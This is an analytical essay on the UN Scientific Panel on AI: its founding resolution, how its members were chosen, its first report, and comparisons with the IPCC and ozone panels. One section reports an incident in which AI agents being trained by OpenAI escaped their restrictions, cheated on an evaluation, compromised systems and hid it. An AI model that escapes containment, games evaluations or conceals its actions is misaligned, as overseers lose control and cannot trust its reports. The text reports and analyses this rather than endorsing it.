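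But governments can be linked to a scientific panel without editing its reports. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, they appoint the experts and question them but do not edit what they write. A body that oversaw only the Panel's procedures would have been closer to that model than to the IPCC's. The Plenary on AI would have gone further by discussing the Panel's work and offering input on it.

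The blocs agreed on two other points. Governments wanted to shield the Panel from large technology companies, whose money, Oweke argued, steers research towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society. They also wanted to keep UN agencies at a distance. Agencies compete for a shrinking pool of donations, and Oweke accused them of lobbying governments to expand their own mandates and of giving self-serving advice on the rules. Governments wanted the UN to handle only administration and logistics, and refused to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

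The March draft named the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO as sources of staff for the Panel's secretariat, but from June the text referred only to capacities across the UN system. The change made little difference in practice, since the office's head, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the secretariat, and the ITU and UNESCO help to staff it. The secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work, but the same three bodies helped to choose the Panel's members by reviewing the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*.

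### What the Assembly adopted

The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025. At the same meeting the United States demanded a vote on another resolution, but it let this one pass. The provisions on the Panel, in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), come to this:

1. Forty members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs.
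2. Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep doing so.
3. The Secretary-General holds an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints.
4. The Panel synthesises existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, along with any thematic briefs it considers necessary.
5. The co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views", and the Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue.
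6. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue deals with military uses of AI.
7. The UN supports both within its existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions, which must be public.
8. The Assembly may decide on the continuation of these terms when it reviews the Compact.

None of these provisions gives governments the right to approve, amend or comment on a draft. Governments also have no role in choosing the Panel's leaders, whereas they elect the IPCC's. Under the March draft, the Secretary-General would have appointed the co-chairs.

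The military exclusion became broader during the talks, and by July it covered all the work of the Panel and the Dialogue, not only the resolution itself. Global Partners Digital had warned that the exclusion could leave out systems with both civilian and military uses. The Panel can presumably study how criminals use AI to break into computer networks, but it is less clear whether it could discuss an army's use of the same tool.

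The exchanges with the Assembly are the main part of the plenary that remains. The co-chairs must listen but do not have to act on what they hear. At the first exchange, on 19 June 2026, the EU suggested nine topics for thematic briefs, from children to cybersecurity, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The EU had defended the Panel's independence in the negotiations and was now openly trying to influence its agenda, though it had no power to insist.

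Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, asked whether the Panel's first report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", including ones for developing countries. The EU seemed to recognise that a non-prescriptive report could not make such recommendations, and asked how the Panel would tell governments that a finding required action without exceeding its mandate. Both blocs had accepted the non-prescriptive wording in 2025 but apparently expected different things from it.

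Governments were more cautious about their own commitments. The first revision provided for a declaration on AI governance that the Assembly would adopt, the third for a separate resolution, and the fourth for a negotiated declaration. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) considered this the fourth draft's main change. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue only consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, although the Group of 77 had asked for a clear outcome. The Panel therefore gained its independence, but governments had promised very little in response to its findings.

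### What the resolution left out

The resolution contains no rules of procedure and does not say how the Panel should write them. Oweke attributed this to political expediency, because governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of governments decides how experts prepare reports, handle conflicts of interest and settle disagreements. The UN Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must both write and apply such rules. Oweke noted that most of the 40 members know little of UN procedure and meet mainly online.

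Governments do not control the Panel's rules, so hostile ones cannot block changes to them. The IPCC's authors lack this freedom. But the Panel also has no agreed rule to cite if a government, a company or one of its own members puts pressure on it. The resolution does not settle who may review a draft, how much agreement a finding needs or how to record dissent. It also does not say who judges a conflict of interest once a member has disclosed it, or whether that member must then leave the discussion. The ozone panels have written rules on both of these conflict-of-interest questions.

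On the day the Assembly appointed the Panel's members, Britain's representative urged them to agree among themselves how to write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish the procedures. In June the EU asked how the Panel handled conflicts of interest and scientific disagreements. By then the members had created working groups and a small editorial group, which any member could join.

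Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) thought this was not enough. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, written a week after the Panel's first publication, they complained that it had released neither individual declarations of interest nor a method for reaching conclusions when members disagree. They did not claim that anyone had captured the Panel, and Virginia Dignum had herself served on the Advisory Body that proposed it.

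They also considered it unclear whether governments could filter the Panel's reports, as governments do with the IPCC's summaries, but the resolution has no approval step and the UN has stated that it does not review the findings. Their complaint about declarations of interest is stronger, because Panel members must disclose their interests but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures or act on them. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them.

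### The vote on the members

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Guterres announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and the Assembly considered them eight days later. The United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly voted 117 to two in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The other 72 members did not vote. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

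The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected to the Panel "as currently constituted". She called the Panel and the Dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate, and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" AI. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, she added that the United States would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained about the "nontransparent" way the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

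The Panel cannot set rules or prescribe policy, so the criticism that it amounts to regulation is mistaken. That criticism applies slightly more to the Dialogue, because governments could base later rules on its "common understandings". The concern about authoritarian influence is harder to dismiss, because governments can nominate candidates and some members have close ties to their state. But the nationality limit holds China to two members, the same number as the United States, and neither country can change the text of the Panel's reports.

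The complaint about transparency has some force. The UN published its criteria, but outsiders cannot easily tell how three agencies cut more than 2,600 applicants to 40. Governments then had eight days to examine the names and had to vote on all 40 together. Ukraine supported the Panel but had serious reservations about Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. He is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Ukraine could only accept him, reject everyone or abstain.

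A vote on each name would have made it easier for governments to remove people they disliked, and large blocs could have excluded scientists for political reasons. The single list protected the members from that. It also left the choice largely to the Secretary-General and the agencies that advised him. The richer countries had wanted roughly this when they opposed a government role, but no one had wanted the agencies to have that role.

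In the same month, the second edition of the Safety Report came out without American backing. The United States withdrew its support quietly, whereas the vote put its opposition on record at the start of the Panel's work. Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado are nevertheless members of the Panel, and like the others they represent only themselves.

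### Members who work for technology companies

Governments had agreed to keep technology companies at a distance, but they never barred company employees from membership. Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists them under four different countries:

| Member | Listed country | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Microsoft |
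| Joëlle Barral | France | Google DeepMind |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Meta |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Salesforce |

The limits in the resolution do little to prevent this. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, but the four work for different companies and none counts as American. A large share of the Panel could work for the technology industry without breaking either limit. The nationality rule also does little to restrict where members work. At least six members listed under other countries hold posts at American universities, including Ressa, who teaches at Columbia.

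Other members have smaller commercial interests. Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business before becoming director of a Chinese research laboratory. In June, EU diplomats asked the co-chairs how they would keep members' employers out of the Panel's internal deliberations.

The International Chamber of Commerce had a reasonable case for including company scientists, since much of the evidence about advanced AI never leaves the firms that build it. But the ozone treaty's technology panel admitted CFC producers only to its committees and still got their knowledge. The Safety Report asks companies to review drafts, but its writers decide the content. On the UN Panel, company employees help decide what the reports contain.

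Four of the Panel's 40 members cannot impose a conclusion, but they might be able to block one. That depends on how the Panel defines consensus, which the resolution does not settle. Their presence matters most when the Panel discusses subjects in which their employers have a direct stake, such as the concentration of power in a few companies. A public rule requiring members to withdraw from these discussions would solve much of the problem, but it would also exclude some of the people who know most about the subject.

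### Money and renewal

The UN does not pay the Panel's members. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, pointed out that reports still cost money and that scientists in poorer countries may find it hard to contribute unpaid time. The Panel relies on voluntary support for much of what the UN's existing budget does not cover. Tucker and colleagues found that the Panel's first publication names as donors Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but does not give amounts or conditions.

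Spain co-led the negotiations and offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting, which took place in Madrid in April 2026. Nothing suggests that it asked for anything in return. But Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's co-chairs, told the Assembly in June that in-person meetings were vital and appealed to governments to keep paying for them. Tucker and colleagues proposed pooling contributions so that no donor's money would support a particular report. The IPCC's troubles in 2026 suggest another reason for pooling, since a panel that depends on a few donors can lose much of its budget when one leaves.

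The renewal clause gives governments their strongest remaining means of influence over the Panel. The second revision would have required the Assembly to review the Panel and the Dialogue in the session that begins in September 2027. Under the final text, the Assembly "may" consider and decide whether to continue their terms of reference, and the resolution does not make clear what happens if it takes no decision. The members' terms run until February 2029, so any review in that session would fall in the second half of their service. The Panel plans its first full annual report for 2027, and governments may have only that report and a few shorter texts to judge it by when they decide.

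## The UN scientific panel on AI: its first report and first brief

The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and a shorter thematic brief on 21 September. Its members alone decided what went into them, and no government approved either text. Both texts mostly present evidence, though some sentences in the report amount to advice. UN officials and journalists went further and presented the findings as calls for action.

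### A report in a month and a half

The General Assembly had appointed the 40 members in February. Maria Ressa said at the launch that they wrote the report "in about a month and a half", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. By comparison, the IPCC spent almost three years on its special report on 1.5°C of warming. The AI panel's report, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), covers seven areas, including health, the economy, security and human rights, and has nearly 400 references.

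Ressa summarized the findings in three headlines: AI's progress is not slowing, power is concentrating in a few companies and countries, and nobody can guarantee control of the most advanced systems. The members also covered subjects that the 2026 Safety Report had dropped, such as bias, the environment and the gap between countries. They noted that machine translation in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

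The panel reported conflicting evidence on employment. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel therefore listed the labour market among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

It is less clear how far the members agreed. Ressa said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that the report was "the minimum we all agree on". The printed disclaimer describes only a "broad consensus" and doesn't require any member to endorse every point. If Ressa is right, a minister can treat each finding as a cautious lower limit, but under the disclaimer some members may reject any given sentence. The disclaimer is the safer guide, because it appears in the published text and Ressa was speaking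 off the cuff to reporters.

The report describes disagreements in the research, for example over AI's effect on productivity, but does not record where the panel's members disagreed. It also does not use the IPCC's standard terms for how certain each finding is, so a reader cannot easily tell whether the claim about Danish employment is more certain than the claim that AI is eroding people's shared sense of reality.

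The haste left some mistakes. According to the executive summary, over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. A later chapter gives roughly 60 per cent, counts from 1940 and limits the claim to the United States. According to one passage, most targets of deepfake pornography are women, while according to another, 99 per cent of all deepfake videos target women and girls. These mistakes don't change the main findings, but the summary is the part officials are most likely to read. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offers the summary in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French.

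The passage on open-source AI is more awkward. It calls such AI "a critical pillar" of modern technology and lists Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat among the models that had shaped it. Each of those companies employs one Panel member. The passage also warns that nobody can withdraw a powerful open model after its release. Nothing suggests that members wrote about their own employers' products, but Tucker and colleagues had complained that the Panel published no declarations of interest, so readers cannot check who recused themselves. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters story, nevertheless described the members as independent of any government, institution or company.

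### Finding, option or recommendation

At the launch Yoshua Bengio, Ressa's fellow co-chair, explained why the Panel does not make recommendations. He said that truth and preferences are different things, and that mixing them distorts the truth. He mentioned the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summaries, and said that people who had seen it had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart. But the IPCC has always had to avoid recommendations too. Its troubles came from letting governments approve the text, so his example is an argument against that approval.

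An assessment's neutrality depends on the wording of its individual sentences. A finding is a claim that evidence could settle. An option is a measure that might work, described without urging anyone to adopt it. A recommendation is a statement that someone should act.

| Subject | What the Panel wrote | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | AI models get almost perfect scores on more and more standard tests | Finding |
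| Children | Banning all generative AI for minors would conflict with useful educational and health tools | Finding about a policy's effects |
| National capacity | Building national and regional AI safety institutes "may help" | Option |
| Money | Shared financing, such as the Global Fund on AI that António Guterres has proposed, "may help" | Option |
| International talks | A platform based at the UN is "one promising option" | Option, with a preference |
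| International talks | Platforms where developers, governments and scientists can talk "are critical" | Recommendation |
| Company incentives | "Legal incentives are needed" for safer systems | Recommendation |
| Disinformation | The "most urgent governance shift" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it | Recommendation |

The difference often depends on a word or two. Saying that a measure "may help" leaves the choice to the government, but calling it "needed" or "critical" does not. The finding about children is worded neutrally, but it gives only the drawbacks of a ban, so a reader would conclude that a ban was a bad idea.

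The members had a respectable argument for suggesting a UN platform. They judged the AI summits, standards bodies and conferences such as Shanghai's World AI Conference each to be "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and proposed the platform to complement them. But the UN created the Panel and had already created the Global Dialogue, so an American official who believes that the UN should stay out of AI could quote this passage as a UN body arguing for a larger UN.

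Some of the sentences with "needed" are easy to defend, such as the one saying that guardrails are needed to stop people from accidentally using general-purpose chatbots for medical diagnosis. Almost everyone shares that goal, and research could show whether guardrails achieve it. The sentence on legal incentives is harder to defend, because it implies that voluntary measures are not enough, and the members cited no study for it. They also admitted, near the end, that evidence on how well governance instruments work in practice "remains thin". In the voice-cloning example, the equivalent would be telling governments to require call-backs before anyone had tested them.

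In their strongest sentence, which is about AI agents, the members wrote that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting should change so that society does "not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Elsewhere they warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes. The members probably meant something milder than a ban on some existing systems, though the two passages together would support one if taken literally.

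These are a few sentences in a report of almost 60 pages. None of them names a particular law, threshold or country, so a government could accept them all and still choose between many policies. The Safety Report contains a similar lapse when it calls contingency planning "essential". But the Panel's sentences weaken Bengio's assurance that the Panel makes no recommendations. Ressa was more candid about the passage on disinformation, which she called the report's "strongest directional claim". At an IPCC approval session, a delegate would probably have objected to several of these sentences as policy advice. The Panel could get much the same protection, without involving governments, by asking two or three members to read each draft solely to look for policy advice.

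### Handing the report to governments

Reporters at the launch kept asking for recommendations. One asked whether an international body should examine new models before companies release them. Bengio replied that recommending such a body was not the Panel's role. Ressa said this neutrality made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila", and that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", at the Global Dialogue.

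The Dialogue has no regulatory powers, and its consultations on "common understandings" are not due until its second session. Governments could discuss the report when they met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, but they were not asked under the resolution to make any decisions based on it. They had received the text on the morning of the launch, at the same time as the public.

An AFP reporter raised a harder objection. The IPCC had described the science of climate change for years and "it didn't work", she said, so a panel that could not recommend anything might have the same weakness. Bengio answered that the political work belonged to the Dialogue, and that scientists could also speak out elsewhere, as he and Ressa do. His answer is consistent with the Panel's mandate, but it also means that the Panel's influence depends on a forum with little power and on what its members do as private citizens.

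In return, the Panel promised to take account of the Dialogue's outcomes and said it was ready "to take on new tasks as set by Member States". The resolution lets Panel members choose the subjects of their briefs, so they were volunteering to share that choice with governments. This could make the Panel's work more useful to governments, especially those that sought a closer link to it during the 2025 negotiations. The offer does not cover what happens if a task is politically loaded or if two blocs set conflicting tasks. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties as a whole put questions to the technology panel, so no single government can set the agenda. The UN Panel would need a similar filter before it accepted requests.

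### A brief on the Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating escaped their restrictions, cheated on a test and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

OpenAI disclosed the breach in July, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September, as heads of government were arriving in New York for the General Assembly.

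An IPCC report could not appear that quickly, because governments have a say at almost every stage. The Panel can issue a brief whenever it considers one necessary. The Panel also had little primary research to wait for. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* relies on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by METR (an independent organisation that evaluates AI models) and wider research.

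The Panel also saved time by publishing an "advance unedited version". It promised to post updates at the same address and keep earlier versions available, so that readers can see what changed. The Safety Report goes to outside specialists and government nominees before publication, but the Panel was not required to send its draft to either. On the day the brief came out, Guterres invited experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it, in effect asking for review after publication. Publishing first and revising later is reasonable for a text about a recent event, as long as the Panel does revise it, though a correction in November would not help a minister who had already quoted the September version.

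Relying on company disclosures is a more serious limit. Both companies had reasons to choose carefully what they revealed, and the Panel has no power to demand more. The members could, however, check the companies' accounts against METR's investigation.

Common Dreams quoted the central argument at length. When an ordinary AI system gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, making it more competent usually helps. But if a system consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, which researchers call misalignment, greater competence can make matters worse because the system gets better at reaching the wrong goal. The members concluded that the incident was an example of misalignment, because the agents had pursued the goal of cheating on an evaluation, which no developer had given them, and had gone to great lengths to hide it.

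The brief is more cautious about the future. It defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It does not estimate how likely a severe case is or when one might happen, but it does not treat this uncertainty as reassuring. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), adds that stopping the incident did not guarantee control over more capable systems.

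The brief follows the rule against recommendations more closely than the July report does, at least by the Panel's own description. The members reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage risk, and presented these methods as options. They also observed that AI failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. A reader can easily infer that countries should share incident reports, but the members left governments to draw that conclusion.

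Loss of control was in one respect an odd subject for the Panel's first brief. In July the Panel had named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as likely topics, though it had added that it would respond to pressing issues as they arose. Bengio said that in June governments had asked the co-chairs many questions about the gap between countries that build AI and those that do not. At the end of September the Panel's website listed only the brief on loss of control, an issue on which Bengio campaigns. The incident explains the choice well enough, but a developing country hoping for help with access to AI could fairly feel that the Panel had first addressed the concerns of the countries with the most advanced AI companies.

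### From "may be" to "must"

According to the press release, the members suggested that AI safety "may be becoming" a question of collective security as well as corporate governance. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* put this more strongly, saying that AI safety "must no longer be treated merely as a corporate governance issue". The newspaper also reported that the UN had called for a comprehensive review of the technology. The headline of Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) came from the UN's own news service.

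The press release was also partly to blame. It said that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", and it quoted a Panel member, Qinghua Lu, as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". It mentioned the Panel's non-prescriptive mandate only in the standard description at the end. It also printed one of Lu's sentences twice, and Hindustan Times repeated most of the duplicate. Many readers will have learned of the brief only through the release. The Panel had much more control over the release than over headlines, and it could have added one line saying that the brief makes no recommendations.

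The Secretary-General went further than the panel's members. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," he said at the July launch. He said he had drawn his own lesson, that governments and the public lose influence over AI the longer it develops without common rules. He then left before the co-chairs spoke, "in full respect for the panel's independence."

As a political official, Guterres is entitled to urge governments to act, and by leaving he made it clear that the advice was his. But his advice, "do not wait", takes a side on the evidence dilemma, which the members had presented as a choice between two risks. At the launch, Ressa gave both risks equal weight, saying that policy fails when it waits for evidence and also when it acts without it. A government that thinks early rules would entrench bad measures can accept everything in the report and still reject Guterres's advice.

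In a written statement he blurred this distinction. According to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*, he wrote of the report, "Its message is clear", and said the message included a rising cost of waiting. The members had given a similar warning, that clear evidence might come too late, but they had not weighed the harms of waiting against those of acting. In the same article Ressa called the risks "too high", which is a judgement about how much risk people should accept.

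Amandeep Gill, whose office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, made a different kind of overstatement. The United Nations quoted him as saying that the facts about AI's uneven benefits were now "independently verified, and impossible to set aside", but the Panel summarises existing research and does no research of its own to verify it.

Guterres also has a stake in what the Panel writes. He proposed its members to the Assembly, and the report mentions his proposed Global Fund on AI as a possible way for countries to share the cost of developing AI. The members may well have judged the Fund on its merits, but a sceptic could point out that they named no rival proposal.

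### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On the day the brief came out, 22 countries adopted a declaration on the sidelines of the General Assembly. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister led the effort. The signatories declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. They asked governments to build on existing bodies and to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds.

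dpa-AFX reported that the declaration indicated a need for an independent supervisory body. The wording that Guterres noted is more tentative, because a government can explore an idea for years without acting on it. The signatories were also a small group, with 22 of the UN's 193 members.

Unlike the Panel, their institution would make rules and help to check compliance, much like the separate governance organisation that Ho and colleagues sketched in 2023 alongside their scientific commission. The thresholds would be the hardest part, because deciding when a model has crossed one combines a measurement with a judgement about how much risk to accept. If the institution both set the thresholds and measured the models, it would have the same problem as Scholefield and colleagues' proposal, in which one network assesses a model and decides what happens to it. An outside scientific body could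 do the measuring instead, but the Panel is not equipped for it, because its members are unpaid and it has no access to unreleased models.

The shared date is weak evidence that the brief led to the declaration. Leaders would normally have settled the text of such a declaration before they arrived, and the incident had been public since July. Guterres did connect the two that evening, when he issued a statement supporting the brief and welcoming the Finnish and Norwegian leadership. That connection helps the signatories present their call as a response to science, but it is less helpful to the Panel, because governments that oppose a new institution may come to see the brief as part of the campaign for one.

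### Bengio's two chairs

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, so the two main international assessments of AI share a leader. The Panel's July report relies on the 2026 Safety Report for several of its main claims, including the evidence dilemma, the statement that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill, and the judgement that current governance instruments are insufficient. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee for the first Safety Report, also sits on the Panel.

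The Panel had good reason to use the Safety Report, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, because it was new and had only six weeks to write. The overlap also makes it easier to avoid duplicated work. But it makes agreement between the two reports weaker evidence than it looks, as with the Singapore Consensus and the IDAIS statements. It also ties their reputations together, so a government that distrusts Bengio has a reason to discount both. The United States has already declined to back the Safety Report and voted against the Panel's membership.

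His advocacy complicates this. In July, as co-chair, he declined to say whether an international body should examine new models. Two days after the September brief, which made no recommendations, the UK government published his speech telling the Security Council that "we must act now". In October he signed the scientists' open letter asking for an international body to oversee how developers contain dangerous models. Each statement is defensible, and he had told reporters in July that he was active in policy outside the Panel. But officials who hear all three may lose track of which role he was speaking in.

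Ressa showed one way to handle this at the launch, when she prefaced a remark about citizens pressuring governments by saying she was not speaking as a panel chair. Bengio gave Transformer a similar disclaimer about the Safety Report. Such disclaimers help the people who hear them, but reporters often leave them out. A firmer rule could be for co-chairs to avoid campaigning on a subject while the Panel is assessing it. That would protect the Panel's credibility, but Bengio's prominence is part of the reason people listen to it, and he might not have taken the post on those terms.

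He has not had full control of the text, however. Forty people from 37 countries had to accept the July report, at least broadly, and it covers languages, schools and farming at as much length as loss of control. The Panel's resolution does not give its co-chairs the final say over content that the Chair of the Safety Report has.

### The timetable for New York

The Panel's next annual report is to inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to its web page. The members will have had about ten months since the preliminary report, which they had a month and a half to prepare. This should leave time for outside review, consistent figures and a record of disagreements, which the July report lacked. Governments had five days to read that report before the Geneva meeting, and many would need longer to consult their own experts. To give them a month or two, the Panel would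 have to finish by March or April.

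## What the cases show about independence and influence

The table compares six bodies at the four points where negotiators can affect an assessment: its questions, authors, text and audience. It also shows whether each body may recommend policy, how often it reports, and one effect it has had on rules, if researchers or participants have described any.

| | IPCC | Ozone technology panel | Safety Report | UN Panel | Singapore Consensus | IDAIS |
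|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Governments, through the outline | The treaty's members | Governments broadly, the Chair in detail | The Assembly broadly, the Panel in detail | A group of scientists | The scientists who convene it |
| Who picks the authors | Elected bureaus, from governments' nominees and others | The treaty's members | The Chair | Secretary-General proposes, Assembly appoints | The organisers | The organisers |
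| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for summaries | The panel | The Chair | The Panel | The drafters, after comments | The signatories |
| May it recommend policy? | No | Technical advice only | No | No | Research priorities only | Yes |
| Who must receive it | The climate convention's science body | The treaty's members, who must use it in their reviews | Nobody | The Global Dialogue | Nobody | Nobody |
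| How often it reports | Every six or seven years, plus special reports | At least every four years, plus requests | Yearly, plus updates | Yearly, plus briefs | 2025 and 2026 | Five statements since 2023 |
| Effect on rules | Its early treaty elements saved negotiators time before 1992 | Earlier phase-out of methyl bromide | None traced | None traced | None traced | None traced |

The only two bodies with a documented effect on rules, the IPCC and the ozone panel, are also the only two that serve a treaty. This is weak evidence that the AI bodies should move closer to governments, because those bodies are also the youngest (the oldest dates from 2023) and there is no AI treaty for them to affect.

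Governments control the IPCC's summaries and the ozone panel's membership, so ranking the two by "independence" would mean little. The ozone panel, whose text governments cannot edit, has the better record.

### What researchers have found across many assessments

Environmental researchers have compared many more bodies than these. *Global environmental assessments* (Mitchell, Clark, Cash and Dickson, 2006) covers subjects as different as biosafety, long-lived pollutants and sea-level rise in Maine and Hawaii. The editors concluded that influence depends on salience, credibility and legitimacy, and that the process of producing a report matters at least as much as the report itself. Officials who have spent two years arguing over the questions are more likely to use the answers than officials who receive a finished volume. Clark and Cash had also written the earlier papers on these three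 qualities, so the book extends their framework but does not test it independently.

Riousset, Flachsland and Kowarsch (2017), in *Global environmental assessments*, asked participants in two assessments how the work had affected policy. The assessments were the fifth Global Environment Outlook, a broad survey by UNEP, and the IPCC report on cutting emissions whose summary governments approved in Berlin. Participants said the work had created or changed contacts between people, and that this affected how ideas spread. If they were right, the Berlin report may have had effects that its summary does not show. But their accounts may be biased, because people who have given years of unpaid work to a report have a motive to believe that it mattered.

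*What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (Andresen, Baral and colleagues, 2018) compares international arrangements on whaling, climate, ozone, biodiversity, acid rain in Europe and pollution of the North Sea. It concludes that the design of a scientific committee matters but "is seldom decisive", and that the nature of the problem usually matters more. It calls a problem "benign" when governments' interests mostly coincide and the science is clear, and "malign" when governments are in deep conflict.

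Political conflict seems to do more damage than scientific doubt. Scientists have long agreed that biodiversity loss is severe, yet the loss has sped up since governments adopted a treaty to stop it.

Whaling shows that governments can also go further than scientists advise. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to ban commercial whaling, although its scientific committee had recommended a more selective approach. Andresen and colleagues attribute this to a clash of values between supporters and opponents of whaling, which left little room for evidence. The ban was a success in that most of the Commission's members got what they wanted, but not when judged by the 1946 convention's promise of orderly development of the whaling industry.

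The political scientist Peter Haas gives committee design more weight. In *When Does Power Listen to Truth?* (2004), he argued that science influences governments most when scientists develop it independently of politicians and present it only after reaching agreement among themselves. If politicians become involved while experts still disagree, each side can adopt the experts who suit it, and any later agreement looks like a political compromise.

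In early talks on acid rain and the North Sea, Britain resisted action by saying that the evidence was inconclusive. The agreements worked better as scientific consensus grew. This supports Haas on the value of consensus but does not show that shielding the scientists produced that consensus.

Andresen and colleagues cite Haas for the criticism that the IPCC may lose influence because people can question its independence. They add that most analysts believe government involvement has instead made it more legitimate and relevant. Haas has since put more weight on legitimacy, writing in *The Epistemic Authority of Solution-Oriented Global Environmental Assessments* (2017) that assessments that compare solutions depend on legitimacy for their influence. He also co-wrote *A road map for global environmental assessments* with Kowarsch, Jabbour and others. They believe that well-designed assessments,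 typically run between governments, have more potential for legitimacy and official support than the alternatives. Another co-author, Robert Watson, once chaired the IPCC, so they were partly judging their own work.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if they apply to different questions. Scientists can work out what causes a harm largely among themselves. Comparing remedies requires deciding which remedies and which costs to include, and governments left out of that decision can fairly object.

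Roger Pielke Jr., another political scientist, is more concerned with what experts offer officials. His book *The Honest Broker* (2007) distinguishes several roles for experts. An "issue advocate" argues for one choice, while an "honest broker" sets out the range of choices, including some the official had not considered, and leaves the decision to the official. Pielke contrasts people who see a tornado coming with people arguing about abortion. The first group all want to survive, so information about the tornado's path nearly settles what to do. The second group want different things, and better data will not resolve their disagreement. Pielke thinks experts in such disputes should either widen the options or advocate openly. He objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which experts push a policy while claiming only to report the science.

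Pielke's honest broker, advising a government on voice-cloning fraud, would describe call-backs, liability for AI companies, public warnings and doing nothing, with the likely effects of each. By this standard, the IDAIS signatories are open advocates. The UN Panel came closer to stealth advocacy when it wrote that legal incentives "are needed", though probably through haste. The IPCC's emission pathways had a different weakness. Their authors made no recommendations but still relied heavily on one way of removing carbon from the air. Pielke's standard is hard to meet because no panel can list every option. A group with varied views has a better chance of meeting it than a single expert, which is another reason why it matters who picks the authors.

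### Did government approval weaken the findings?

The case for insulation assumes that governments will weaken a text if they have power over it. At the IPCC, governments have mostly left the chapters alone, though authors may avoid writing some things because they expect objections. Governments have weakened the summaries more, but less uniformly than the Berlin example suggests.

Mach and colleagues found that the text also grew on disputed subjects other than the carbon budget. In the same 2013 summary, a passage on the apparent "hiatus" in warming, which journalists had seized on before the session, went from 54 words to 128. In the summary on impacts, the findings on global economic losses more than doubled in length after a draft leaked to the press.

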